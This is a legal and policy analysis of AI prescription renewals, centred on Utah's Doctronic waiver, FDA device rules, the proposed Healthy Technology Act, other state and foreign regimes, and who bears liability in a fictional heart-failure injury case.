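Section 503(b) of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The section relies on each state's licensing of doctors, dentists, nurse practitioners and other prescribers, and does not itself list the eligible professions.

Sara Gerke, the law professor who wrote the *New England Journal of Medicine* article on Utah with Cohen and Parikh, doubts that software can meet this requirement. In a University of Illinois news release about the article, she notes that federal law requires "the prescriber" to authorise a refill. She argues that a practitioner licensed by law plainly means a licensed human physician, and concludes that Utah's programme "might be a violation of the law". "Physician" is too narrow, since nurse practitioners also prescribe,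 but her argument still holds if the prescriber can be any licensed person.

The words "licensed by law" also support reading section 503(b) to include software. When states allowed nurse practitioners to prescribe, the section covered them without an amendment, because it relies on state law to determine who may prescribe. If a state licensed software, the section might cover it in the same way. However, Congress wrote the requirement in 1951 and can only have had people in mind. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, considers it unclear whether "practitioner" can cover a nonhuman entity, and thinks Congress or the courts may have to decide.

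It is harder to argue that an AI system may lawfully prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids, because federal rules require an "individual practitioner" to issue the prescription. Utah's programmes exclude controlled drugs, so this requirement does not affect them.

If a pharmacy dispenses a prescription drug without a valid prescription, the drug counts as "misbranded", and selling it is a crime. Public Citizen says Utah's waiver prevents this. The waiver may do so under Utah law, but the federal act also has a misbranding rule, which Utah cannot suspend. A pharmacist who filled an invalid AI-issued prescription could therefore break federal law even in a state-approved programme.

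The problem is less pressing while a physician approves every renewal, as in the first phase of Doctronic's programme, because the company can argue that the physician is the prescriber and the software only prepares the order. Once the software sends renewals itself, a physician who reviews one afterwards cannot easily be the person who authorised it. Doctronic would then need a different argument, such as that the original doctor's prescription still covers the patient or that the software is itself a practitioner.

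### What a Utah waiver covers

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) created the state's AI office and a programme for relaxing rules while companies test AI. The current text of the Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) allows the office to sign an agreement that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule" that would otherwise prevent it. The relevant state agencies must also sign.

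A company qualifies by showing that it has the technical expertise and enough money, that the possible benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, that it can monitor those risks, and that the test is suitably small. The act does not require a clinical trial or a minimum level of accuracy. According to KSL, Bressman thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The act allowed officials to demand such data but did not require them to.

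Each agreement must state which rules the office has relaxed, what safeguards apply and what patients must be told. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, so a waiver can last up to three years. A company must request an extension at least 30 days before the agreement expires, and the office must decide before the expiry date.

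The power to set aside a law is clearer now than when Doctronic signed in October 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) changed the definition of "regulatory mitigation". The 2024 definition covered restitution to users, time to correct a violation before penalties, reduced fines and "other terms tailored to identified issues", but it did not expressly allow a company to do something that a licensing law prohibited. The new definition, which took effect on 6 May 2026, expressly allows this. The legislature may have been spelling out a power that the office already had, but the older text gives a challenger a stronger argument.

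A waiver also differs from a licence. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic. A promise not to punish someone for practising without a licence does not give them one. The act supports this distinction, since participation "does not constitute an endorsement or approval from the state". Bressman thinks the practical effect is the same. According to KSL, he sees the programme as giving a medical licence to something that is not human, "whether or not we want to call it that".

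Whether Utah's agreement with Doctronic licenses the software or only suspends penalties could decide the case under federal law. Suspending penalties would not make the software "licensed by law", even if federal law lets states choose who can prescribe. A licence would give Doctronic a better argument, but the company would still have to persuade a court that software can be a practitioner.

Gerke has a broader objection to relying on the waiver. She told the University of Illinois that a state waiver does not automatically make unproven medical technology lawful under federal law. Utah's act is consistent with this, because participants must still obey every requirement that their agreement does not expressly relax, and no agreement could relax a federal requirement. The 2026 amendments added "joint interpretation agreements", in which officials clarify how a rule applies to AI, but these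 also cover only state law.

### Whether prescribing software is a medical device

Federal law defines a device largely by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The maker's claims help establish that purpose. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description of Doctronic's software as making a thorough assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process" of a licensed doctor. Such language helps a company persuade a state that its software is competent, but it also makes the software look more like a device. According to Public Citizen, Gerke and her co-authors think Doctronic's software probably is one.

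The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, explains how it interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, the first is that the software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device. The others concern the information it uses, the professional it advises, and whether that professional can check its reasoning. The table applies all four to a potassium warning that a doctor reads and to a renewal that software issues without prior review.

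| Criterion for exemption | Potassium warning to a doctor | Renewal issued by software |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or diagnostic signals | Yes | Probably yes |
| Uses medical information about the patient or from clinical references | Yes | Yes |
| Supports a health professional's decision | Yes | No |
| Lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation | Yes, if it shows the test date and the reason | No, because nobody reviews it before the decision |

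The last criterion requires that the maker not intend the professional to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations", in the statutory words that Hooper Lundy quote. A doctor who sees that a potassium test is 14 months old can look up the result and decide for herself, whereas no professional makes a decision when an AI issues the prescription.

Nolla's acne software probably fails the first criterion as well, because it assesses photographs of the patient's face. Doctronic's software reads a photograph of a pill bottle, which is not obviously a medical image. The case for treating Nolla's product as a device is therefore stronger, even though it mostly prescribes less dangerous drugs.

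The January revision relaxed the rules for some software that clinicians use. Previously, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will now exercise enforcement discretion, choosing not to apply its requirements, when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other criteria for exemption.

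This could help a company whose software recommends one renewal to a doctor and shows her the reasons. Hooper Lundy lists order sets tailored for clinicians and drug formulary guidelines among the functions outside the device rules. But the revision does little for software that deals directly with patients. According to the FDA's summary, the agency's existing policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers, and CITI Program, which trains researchers, describes decision support for these users as "generally device territory".

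Prior review by a physician may therefore answer the practitioner objection without settling whether the software is a device. In Doctronic's first phase, a licensed person approves each prescription, but a chatbot questions the patient and assesses whether a renewal is safe. The FDA could regard that assessment as a device function even though a doctor signs the order. Even if the software fails the exemption, the FDA would still have to show that it meets the general definition of a device.

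### The argument for state control

Doctronic's executives consider their software part of the state-regulated practice of medicine, according to KSL. There is some support for this view in American regulation, where states license and discipline clinicians while the FDA regulates the products they use. When a doctor renews lisinopril, the FDA does not examine her competence or approve her method. If software does the same task under the state's supervision, the company can argue that the state, rather than the FDA, should oversee it.

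Lawyers have raised related concerns about the FDA's plans for generative AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and worries about confusion between regulators.

Software differs from a doctor in ways that make product regulation useful. A company can sell the same program in many states and change it for every patient overnight. If the program has a fault in how it handles kidney disease, a state board that examines a single complaint may miss the pattern. Taking over a clinical task also hasn't exempted software from device law before. The FDA regulates insulin controllers as devices, although they make a decision that a clinician might otherwise make.

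The FDA could judge whether the software works as claimed, while a state decides whether it may prescribe. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, described something close to this when he told Politico, as cited by Becker's Hospital Review, that the state would handle its own authority and leave the FDA to work out its position.

### The FDA's response to Utah

The FDA has not ruled publicly on whether Doctronic's software needs authorisation. Becker's reported that when the programme became public in January 2026, the agency declined to comment and said the issue was outside its regulatory purview. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the states, as it has over medical marijuana, or decide later that the technology needed authorisation.

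KSL reports that an FDA spokesperson later said the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and was committed to both innovation and safety. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission. By September the FDA had cleared a patient-facing large language model from another company, UpDoc, according to a headline in 2 Minute Medicine's *Utah launches first-in-nation pilot for autonomous artificial intelligence prescription renewals*. Clearance applies to a particular product and its intended use, so UpDoc's would not cover Doctronic. By early December 2026, the FDA appears to have taken no public enforcement action against any of Utah's prescribing programmes.

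The FDA's inaction does not make Utah's programme lawful. The agency could later decide to enforce the law, and a court might be asked to interpret the statute in a dispute that does not involve the FDA. In practice, though, Gerke thinks the programme's future "all comes down to the FDA", because the agency can let it continue by interpreting the law in Utah's favour or by choosing not to enforce it.

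On 18 August, FDA (2026) invited comments on generative AI, the agency's clearest indication that it regards prescribing as a possible device function. Its discussion paper classifies software by how serious a wrong output would be and by what the software does. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four kinds of activity: "non-directive", "action directing", "action taking" with a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function.

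Under this scheme, software that renews statins could be as autonomous as software that renews apixaban, but a mistake with apixaban would usually be more serious. Retrospective review is harder to classify, because a physician who reads every case three days later is supervising the software in some sense, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

The FDA is also considering an assessment modelled on medical training. Software would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results with real or simulated patients. One way to do this is shadow deployment, in which the software makes decisions alongside ordinary care but nobody acts on them. Shadow deployment would have avoided the automation bias in Utah's agreement rates.

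The paper discusses whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which would resemble Utah's phased approach. Lenz notes that the agency has endorsed such exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. For prescribing, such an exchange would be hard to justify unless the monitoring included patient outcomes.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not draft guidance and does not address whether the ideas fall within the agency's existing powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA paper leaves open which software functions count as devices. For software agents that carry out several steps, such as questioning a patient and then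 sending an order, the FDA accepts that some may be devices and others may not.

The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that Rick Abramson, who heads the agency's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance". Covington warn that the guidance could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later.

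The federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is also funding autonomous care. Its ADVOCATE programme seeks FDA authorisation for an AI agent to help care for heart patients. 2 Minute Medicine included the agency's progress on autonomous cardiovascular AI in its September headlines. If such an agent were to issue prescriptions, FDA authorisation would settle its status as a device, but the practitioner requirement would still apply.

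### What the Healthy Technology Act would change

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would address the practitioner requirement by adding a paragraph to section 503(b) with a definition followed by two conditions. AGORA's database of AI legislation reproduces the bill's text (*Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025).

The opening definition would include AI and machine learning technology in the term "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug." Human prescribers would keep their authority. The definition would apply only within section 503(b), so it would not make software a doctor under state licensing law or any other federal statute.

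Clause (A) would require the technology to be "authorized pursuant to a statute of the State involved to prescribe the drug involved". Each state could therefore refuse, or allow software to prescribe statins but not blood thinners. Utah's current arrangement might not meet this requirement, because the statute its AI office acts under does not mention prescribing or name any drug. Permission to prescribe lisinopril comes from an agreement with a company. A court could accept that agreement as authorisation "pursuant to" the statute or insist on a more specific law.

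Clause (B) would require the FDA to have approved, cleared or authorised the technology under one of four sections of the act. Section 510(k) is the route that makers of insulin controllers usually take. Section 513 includes a route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and section 515 covers full premarket approval, usually for high-risk devices. Section 564 allows emergency use. The clause does not expressly require the FDA to have authorised the software for prescribing. A retinal screening program, for example, already has clearance, so on a literal reading only state law would stop it from qualifying as a prescriber. Congress could close this gap by requiring the FDA to authorise the software to prescribe the drug concerned.

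The bill does not require prior review, retrospective review or escalation. States and the FDA would have to impose these safeguards. If it became law today, Doctronic would still need FDA authorisation and perhaps a new Utah statute.

The official purpose of the U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) is to "clarify" that AI can qualify as a practitioner. Supporters of Utah's programme could cite that word as a sign that current law already permits AI prescribing. Gerke describes the bill as a change, which implies that current law does not permit it. Neither inference would help much in court, because courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed.

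The bill has made little progress. Its sponsor introduced it in the House on 7 January 2025, and it was still before the Committee on Energy and Commerce in late July 2026, according to the record on PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. An earlier bill with the same aim lapsed, according to AGORA.

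### States that would license or forbid it

Waivers for AI prescribing are spreading faster than licences. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, are relaxing rules for AI, according to KSL. In January, Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic's founders were talking with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that Utah's waivers now cover first prescriptions for acne.

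The Cicero Institute, a policy group that favours medical AI, wants states to go further and license the companies. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the institute's model bill, which would create a new kind of healthcare provider. The most independent class of software could diagnose, treat and prescribe "without the necessity of human supervision" in each case. Lawmakers introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

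Under the latest version, from September 2026, a company would first receive a two-year provisional licence. It would receive a full licence once its software performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". The state would have 90 days to decide on an application. If the state missed that deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

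Such a licence would strengthen the argument that software is "licensed by law", and it might satisfy clause (A) of H.R. 238. But the automatic licence would let a company start treating patients before anyone had checked its evidence, because an office was short of staff. The standard for a full licence is sensible in principle but difficult to apply to renewals, since nobody knows how often prudent human prescribers make mistakes. Adam Meier, the institute's director of health policy, attributes opposition to medical AI mainly to clinicians' economic fears, according to KSL. Those fears may explain some of the opposition, but they do not resolve the objection about missing evidence.

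California has taken the opposite course with Assembly Bill 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the bill bars health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to "independently perform clinical functions" that the law reserves for licensed people. *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, gives writing prescriptions and ordering tests as examples.

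Software in California could still draft a renewal for a doctor to sign. The law also requires these organisations to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care. A clinic that gave a doctor two minutes to sign sixty drafts might have trouble showing that it had taken such steps. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards would probably not be enough, because the software would have prescribed before any licensed person was involved.

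The ban applies to particular organisations, so an online company might argue that it is neither a clinic nor a doctor's office. It would still face California's general prohibition on practising medicine without a licence, and the licensing boards can seek court orders when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. World Journal reports that doctors' groups had opposed earlier versions of the bill as too broad, but the California Medical Association became neutral after the bill's sponsor narrowed the wording. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) notes that Newsom signed two other AI bills affecting healthcare at the same time and vetoed two more whose aims he praised.

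### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China's rules for online care are much more explicit than American federal law. The National Health Commission's 2022 trial rules on supervising internet diagnosis and treatment require the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally. They forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace a doctor in a consultation. Read literally, the ban on automatic generation might even cover a draft that a doctor later signs.

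Chinese measures from 2018 also limit what human doctors may do online. They may treat certain common and chronic illnesses at follow-up, but must have the patient's records and confirm that a physical medical institution has already made the diagnosis. The man with four lisinopril tablets left could qualify for an online follow-up, but only if the doctor had those records. Utah considered requiring a full record for Doctronic's renewals but chose a weaker rule. These online rules did not directly govern the Tianjin transplant trial, because it took place in a hospital and kept a physician's veto.

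Under the definition in the European Union's directive on cross-border healthcare (2011/24/EU), a prescription is issued by "a member of a regulated health profession" who is "legally entitled to do so" in the country of issue. Each member state chooses which professions qualify. The definition governs the recognition of prescriptions in other member states, so it does not by itself ban every national experiment with automated prescribing. But if one country allowed software to prescribe, a patient could not rely on the directive to have the prescription filled in another.

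The EU Medical Device Regulation applies separately. It places software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least class IIa, which requires an independent assessment. The software moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that renewed only moisturising creams might stay in a lower class, while software that renewed apixaban would probably be in a higher one.

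The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk. Makers must design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. This oversight does not necessarily require someone to read each case beforehand, so the AI Act alone might permit retrospective review. National prescribing law would still require a qualified professional to issue the prescription.

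In the United Kingdom, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 allow the supply of a prescription-only medicine on a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner", as listed in regulation 214. Doctors, dentists, and nurses and pharmacists with prescribing qualifications can generally prescribe a wide range of medicines, and some other professions have narrower powers. The list does not include software, and complying with medical device rules would not add it. An AI prescriber would need a change in the law, such as the one ministers made in 2018 to add suitably qualified paramedics.

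Pharmacists in both Britain and Utah may supply some medicines in an emergency without a prescription. In Britain, the pharmacist must normally interview the patient and be satisfied that the need is immediate and that a prescriber has prescribed the medicine before. A man about to run out of lisinopril could already get a short supply without a new prescription, but a health professional would still make the decision.

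## Who answers for a wrong prescription

Suppose a 67-year-old woman in Utah has taken sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure for two years. On Thursday a routine blood test shows a potassium level of 5.9, high enough that most doctors would reduce or pause the drug and repeat the test within days. The result goes to her cardiologist's inbox, and nobody opens it. On Saturday she has one day's tablets left and asks Doctronic for a renewal. She tells the chatbot that she has just had a blood test and that nobody has called her about it. The software has no access to the result and sends a 90-day renewal to her pharmacy. Eleven days later her heart stops. Paramedics revive her, but she has lasting brain damage.

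This fictional case assumes the programme has reached the stage where software sends renewals before a physician reads them. To win compensation for negligence in an American court, the woman would have to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused her injury.

She would struggle to prove causation against any defendant, because her failing kidneys might have stopped her heart even without the tablets. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a careful reviewer would have asked for the result, and a 70% chance that acting on it would have prevented the cardiac arrest. The chance that a review would have prevented the arrest is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, just short of the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Some states, but not all, compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

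### The developer

Her strongest claim over the renewal is probably against Doctronic, which decided what the software would check. She could argue that a careful company would have required a recent potassium result and sent her to a doctor if there was none. The risk was foreseeable, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had discussed missing records in its May memorandum and proposed a blood test for another drug on the list. Under Doctronic's agreement with the office, the software already asks patients whether they have had the blood tests they need, but a yes is of little use without the result.

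Doctronic could reply that it followed a procedure the state had accepted, and that officials had considered requiring full records but decided against it. Courts generally treat compliance with a regulator's conditions as evidence of reasonable care, but rarely as a complete defence. The agreement also preserves "any legally available remedy" for people the software harms.

She could also claim that the software was a defective product. In many states she would have to show that a safer, practical design existed, and she could point to a rule requiring a potassium result. But the software may not count as a product, because American courts have often treated software as a service.

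Federal law blocks many state-law product liability claims over devices with full FDA premarket approval, but usually not over devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Nothing public shows that Doctronic's software has either approval or clearance, so the company probably could not use this defence.

### The physician named on the prescription

The version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* online in late November 2026 makes a physician from an affiliated medical group the named prescriber of each renewal, whether or not she reads the case. The software authorises renewals under her protocol, and each one "constitutes the practice of medicine by that physician". In January, by contrast, the Utah Department of Commerce had announced Doctronic as the first AI to "legally prescribe" routine refills.

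The company's wording helps the patient establish a duty of care, but a breach would be harder to prove. The physician never opened this patient's file, so she did not overlook a missing test in it. Expert witnesses would have to persuade the court that a reasonable physician would not have let a protocol renew this drug under her name without a recent potassium result, and they would have little established practice to compare the protocol with. If the physician had approved the renewal herself, the patient could make the more familiar argument that the physician should have noticed that the result was missing and asked for it.

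The physician might have to pay damages without facing professional discipline. Under the state agreement, Utah's licensing division will not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against a Doctronic physician solely for being the named prescriber, if she does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. This protection may not cover a physician who approves individual renewals, because she does more than serve as the named prescriber. It would also lapse with the agreement, whose original term ended in October.

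### The cardiologist, the pharmacist and the state

The cardiologist had a duty to follow up a test she had ordered. A two-day delay over a weekend might be excusable, but the result went unread for almost two weeks, so the patient has a fairly conventional negligence claim. The cardiologist could answer that she had let the prescription run out so that the patient would come in, and that nobody told her that software had renewed it. The agreement does not require Doctronic to notify the original prescriber. This defence might reduce her share of the blame, but she would still have to explain why the result went unread.

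A pharmacist must fill the prescription accurately and check it against the pharmacy's records. Those records did not contain the potassium result, so the patient would have to show that something else should have prompted the pharmacist to call. In 2003 Utah's Supreme Court held that pharmacists generally have no duty to warn of a drug's ordinary risks, because the prescribing doctor is better placed to weigh them. That reasoning is weaker when no doctor has read the case. Doctronic must label its renewals as AI-generated, and a patient could argue that the label called for extra care. But if pharmacists called about every labelled renewal, automation would save much less time.

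The state allowed the software to renew this drug without test results. Utah Department of Commerce officials said they had "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the programme if it missed safety benchmarks, and described the medical board's role as advisory (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). A claim against the state would probably still fail, because Utah law generally gives it immunity for decisions to grant licences and similar authorisations. Doctronic has also agreed to cover claims against the two state offices that arise from its work under the waiver.

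### The patient's share of the blame

Doctronic might argue that the patient was partly responsible because she did not find out her test result. Utah law reduces damages by the patient's share of the fault, and bars recovery if her share is at least half. Doctronic's terms can also require users to cover the company's losses when a claim arises from information they knew to be false or materially incomplete. This requirement would not apply to her, because her answers to the chatbot were incomplete but honest.

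Dividing fault among several parties can also cost her money. In Utah, each defendant generally pays only its own share, and under Doctronic's terms her claim against the company would go to arbitration while her claim against the cardiologist went to court. Suppose her losses are $2 million, and the arbitrator and the jury each attribute 10% of the fault to the patient. The arbitrator attributes 30% to Doctronic and 60% to the cardiologist, and the jury does the reverse. She collects 30% of her losses from each defendant, or $1.2 million in total, although the defendants' combined share under either decision is $1.8 million.

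### Comparison with a doctor's mistake

According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues contrast errors in automated renewals with ordinary medical errors. When a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, responsibility falls on a named clinician with a licence, a disciplinary board and a malpractice insurer. With an automated renewal, it is spread across the developer, a contracted physician who may have reviewed only an earlier batch of requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms.

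| | A doctor renews the drug | Doctronic's software renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Named clinician | The doctor who made the decision | A physician who may not have read the case |
| Discipline | The state can suspend or revoke the doctor's licence | The state has agreed not to act against the physician merely for being named, but can end the programme |
| Insurance | A malpractice policy held by the doctor or employer | Policies held by the company or its medical group |
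| Records | The doctor must keep a chart that the patient can request | The state has waived a duty to keep and supply medical records, but the company must log the software's decisions |

The waiver of record-keeping could hurt the patient's case, because she needs to show what the software asked and why it approved the renewal. The decision log should contain this information, and federal privacy law may entitle her to some of the company's records. But the agreement does not expressly give patients access to the log.

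The comparison somewhat overstates accountability in conventional medicine. Most patients injured by negligent care never make a claim, and a named doctor can be hard to sue when several clinicians have handled the same case. But if the cardiologist had renewed the tablets without opening her inbox, the patient would at least have known whom to accuse.

### The terms of service and the insurance behind them

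Jaiswal and colleagues reported that Doctronic's terms denied any physician-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Only the arbitration requirement still applies in the same form to prescription renewals in Utah. Doctronic's March 2024 terms did deny that using the service created a professional relationship, and warned that the service "is often wrong" (Doctronic, 2024). By June 2026, the *Terms of Service* had separate provisions for Utah renewals. The November version affirms a relationship with the named physician and exempts these renewals from the general cap on damages, which is the greater of $200 or what the user paid in the previous six months.

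The terms still limit damages in two ways. They cap the company's liability for renewals at its applicable insurance, or that of the medical group, without stating the amount. They also exclude "consequential" losses, which the company might argue include lost earnings or the cost of long-term care. Both limits apply only as far as the law allows, and courts are often reluctant to enforce contracts that restrict compensation for negligent medical care.

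The insurance limit could be read as a cap on the combined payments to all injured patients. If the policy pays at most $3 million a year and one faulty rule injures 12 patients, each with losses of $500,000, their claims would total $6 million and they would recover only half on average.

Patients can opt out of arbitration by sending written notice to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. The woman in the example might still be in hospital when that period ended. The ban on class actions matters more for software than for an individual doctor, because the same software fault can injure many people, and each would have to pay separately for experts to prove it. The terms also specify New York law, which divides fault differently from Utah law, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether that clause covers an injury claim.

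Doctronic's malpractice insurance is unusual because, according to Saag's *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, a physician's newsletter post, it holds the software to the same standard of accountability as a physician. That is useful if it means the insurer will pay for the software's errors. But an insurance policy cannot establish whether Doctronic is liable in the first place, and the full policy does not appear to be public. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a legal commentary, suggests that the cover may influence how future courts and regulators assess responsibility, but notes that the law remains unsettled.

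Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the problem of accountability in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she thought the programme deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because many patients struggle to get renewals. But she was concerned that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability, and called for a clear accountability framework. The summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* on Stanford Law School's website adds that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings.

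Mello's criticisms have been partly addressed. The company now accepts more responsibility in its terms, the state has published some results, and volunteer clinicians have begun checking the company's data. But her point about evaluation still matters for liability, because a patient who could show that the software had repeatedly renewed this drug without a potassium result would have a much stronger case than one who knew only about their own renewal.

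### How prescribers assign responsibility

LaRocco and colleagues gave their 136 US prescribers four cases in which software issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. The cases varied in the software's confidence and whether it had escalated the decision. For each case, respondents rated from 0 to 5 how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the hospital or health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient were.

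On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four cases. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Software's confidence | Clinician's involvement | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None; the software neither showed its confidence nor escalated | Below 0.001 |
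| High | None; the software neither showed its confidence nor escalated | Below 0.001 |
| Low | Saw the confidence, agreed and recorded why | 0.017 |
| High | Saw the confidence, agreed and recorded why | Below 0.001 |

The result does not mean that every organisation scored above the clinician, because patients' low ratings pulled down the average for individuals. Patients received the lowest ratings throughout, even though respondents knew the patients had consented to the use of AI. If the clinician had scored 4, the patient 0.5 and each organisation 3, the organisations would still have had the higher average, 3 compared with 2.25 for individuals. Something similar may have happened when the software escalated, because a caption in the paper makes an exception for those cases. The researchers also counted blanks in partly completed answers as zero, which may have lowered the patients'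 scores further.

When the software did not escalate, the AI company's rating was 0.29 points higher if the software's confidence had been high than if it had been low. Respondents apparently thought a high-confidence mistake was worse, although low confidence is arguably a warning against prescribing without escalation. When the software did escalate, the clinician's rating was 0.16 points higher if the software's confidence had been low.

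LaRocco and colleagues take the 0.16-point difference as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can see the uncertainty and make their own judgement. The evidence for this is weak. The difference is about 3% of the scale, and it comes from an exploratory comparison that the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. Respondents were also rating an "overseeing clinician", not saying what they would accept themselves, so they may have been blaming a doctor who approved a prescription despite a warning.

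The clinician saw the software's confidence in both of the cases compared, so that difference cannot show the effect of revealing it. A better test would have the clinician review every case but see the software's confidence in only half. LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the idea only indirectly. In the written comments, one respondent refused to use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility for its mistakes, while another wanted payment for taking on the liability.

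LaRocco and colleagues propose that responsibility should depend on the kind of uncertainty. They would hold the clinician who makes the final choice responsible when several drugs are defensible, and the developer responsible when the software lacks data on similar patients. The heart-failure case fits neither description neatly, because the software lacked a fact about this patient rather than data on people like her. Still, the developer decided which facts the software would require, so by the same reasoning responsibility would fall mainly on Doctronic.

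### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes claims against software developers easier. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces left unclear. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

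If an EU country allowed software to renew heart-failure drugs and the same injury happened there, the patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer had been careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She could argue that anyone taking this drug is entitled to expect a potassium check before a 90-day renewal.

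The directive also makes her claim easier to prove. Once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the software's decision log, and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the developer can then try to rebut the presumption. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability, so a clause like Doctronic's insurance limit would not bind her.

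The developer might answthat the patient was complaining about medical care rather than a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product, because the advice was a service. The directive does name software as a product, but courts will still have to distinguish a faulty program from mistaken advice. Developers can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though national law may limit this defence. That defence would be unconvincing here, since doctors already know that the drug can raise potassium.

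Claims against doctors and hospitals would remain under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. An injured patient might therefore have an easier case against the developer than against the clinic that chose to use the software.

### Insurance, licences and developer liability

Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small company could pay for at least some of the harm it caused. Utah already asks applicants for their insurance policy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, but its agreement with Doctronic sets no minimum cover. A useful requirement would specify an amount for each injured patient and keep the cover in force after a programme closed, because some injuries are discovered late.

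Insurers would struggle to set a premium. If one renewal in 10,000 caused an injury costing $500,000, full compensation would cost $50 per renewal, more than 12 times Doctronic's $4 fee. Spending the entire fee on compensation would cover only one such injury per 125,000 renewals. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate was that low would take about 375,000 renewals without an injury, far more than Doctronic has completed. Actual premiums could be much lower because many injured patients never claim, but those patients would bear the cost themselves.

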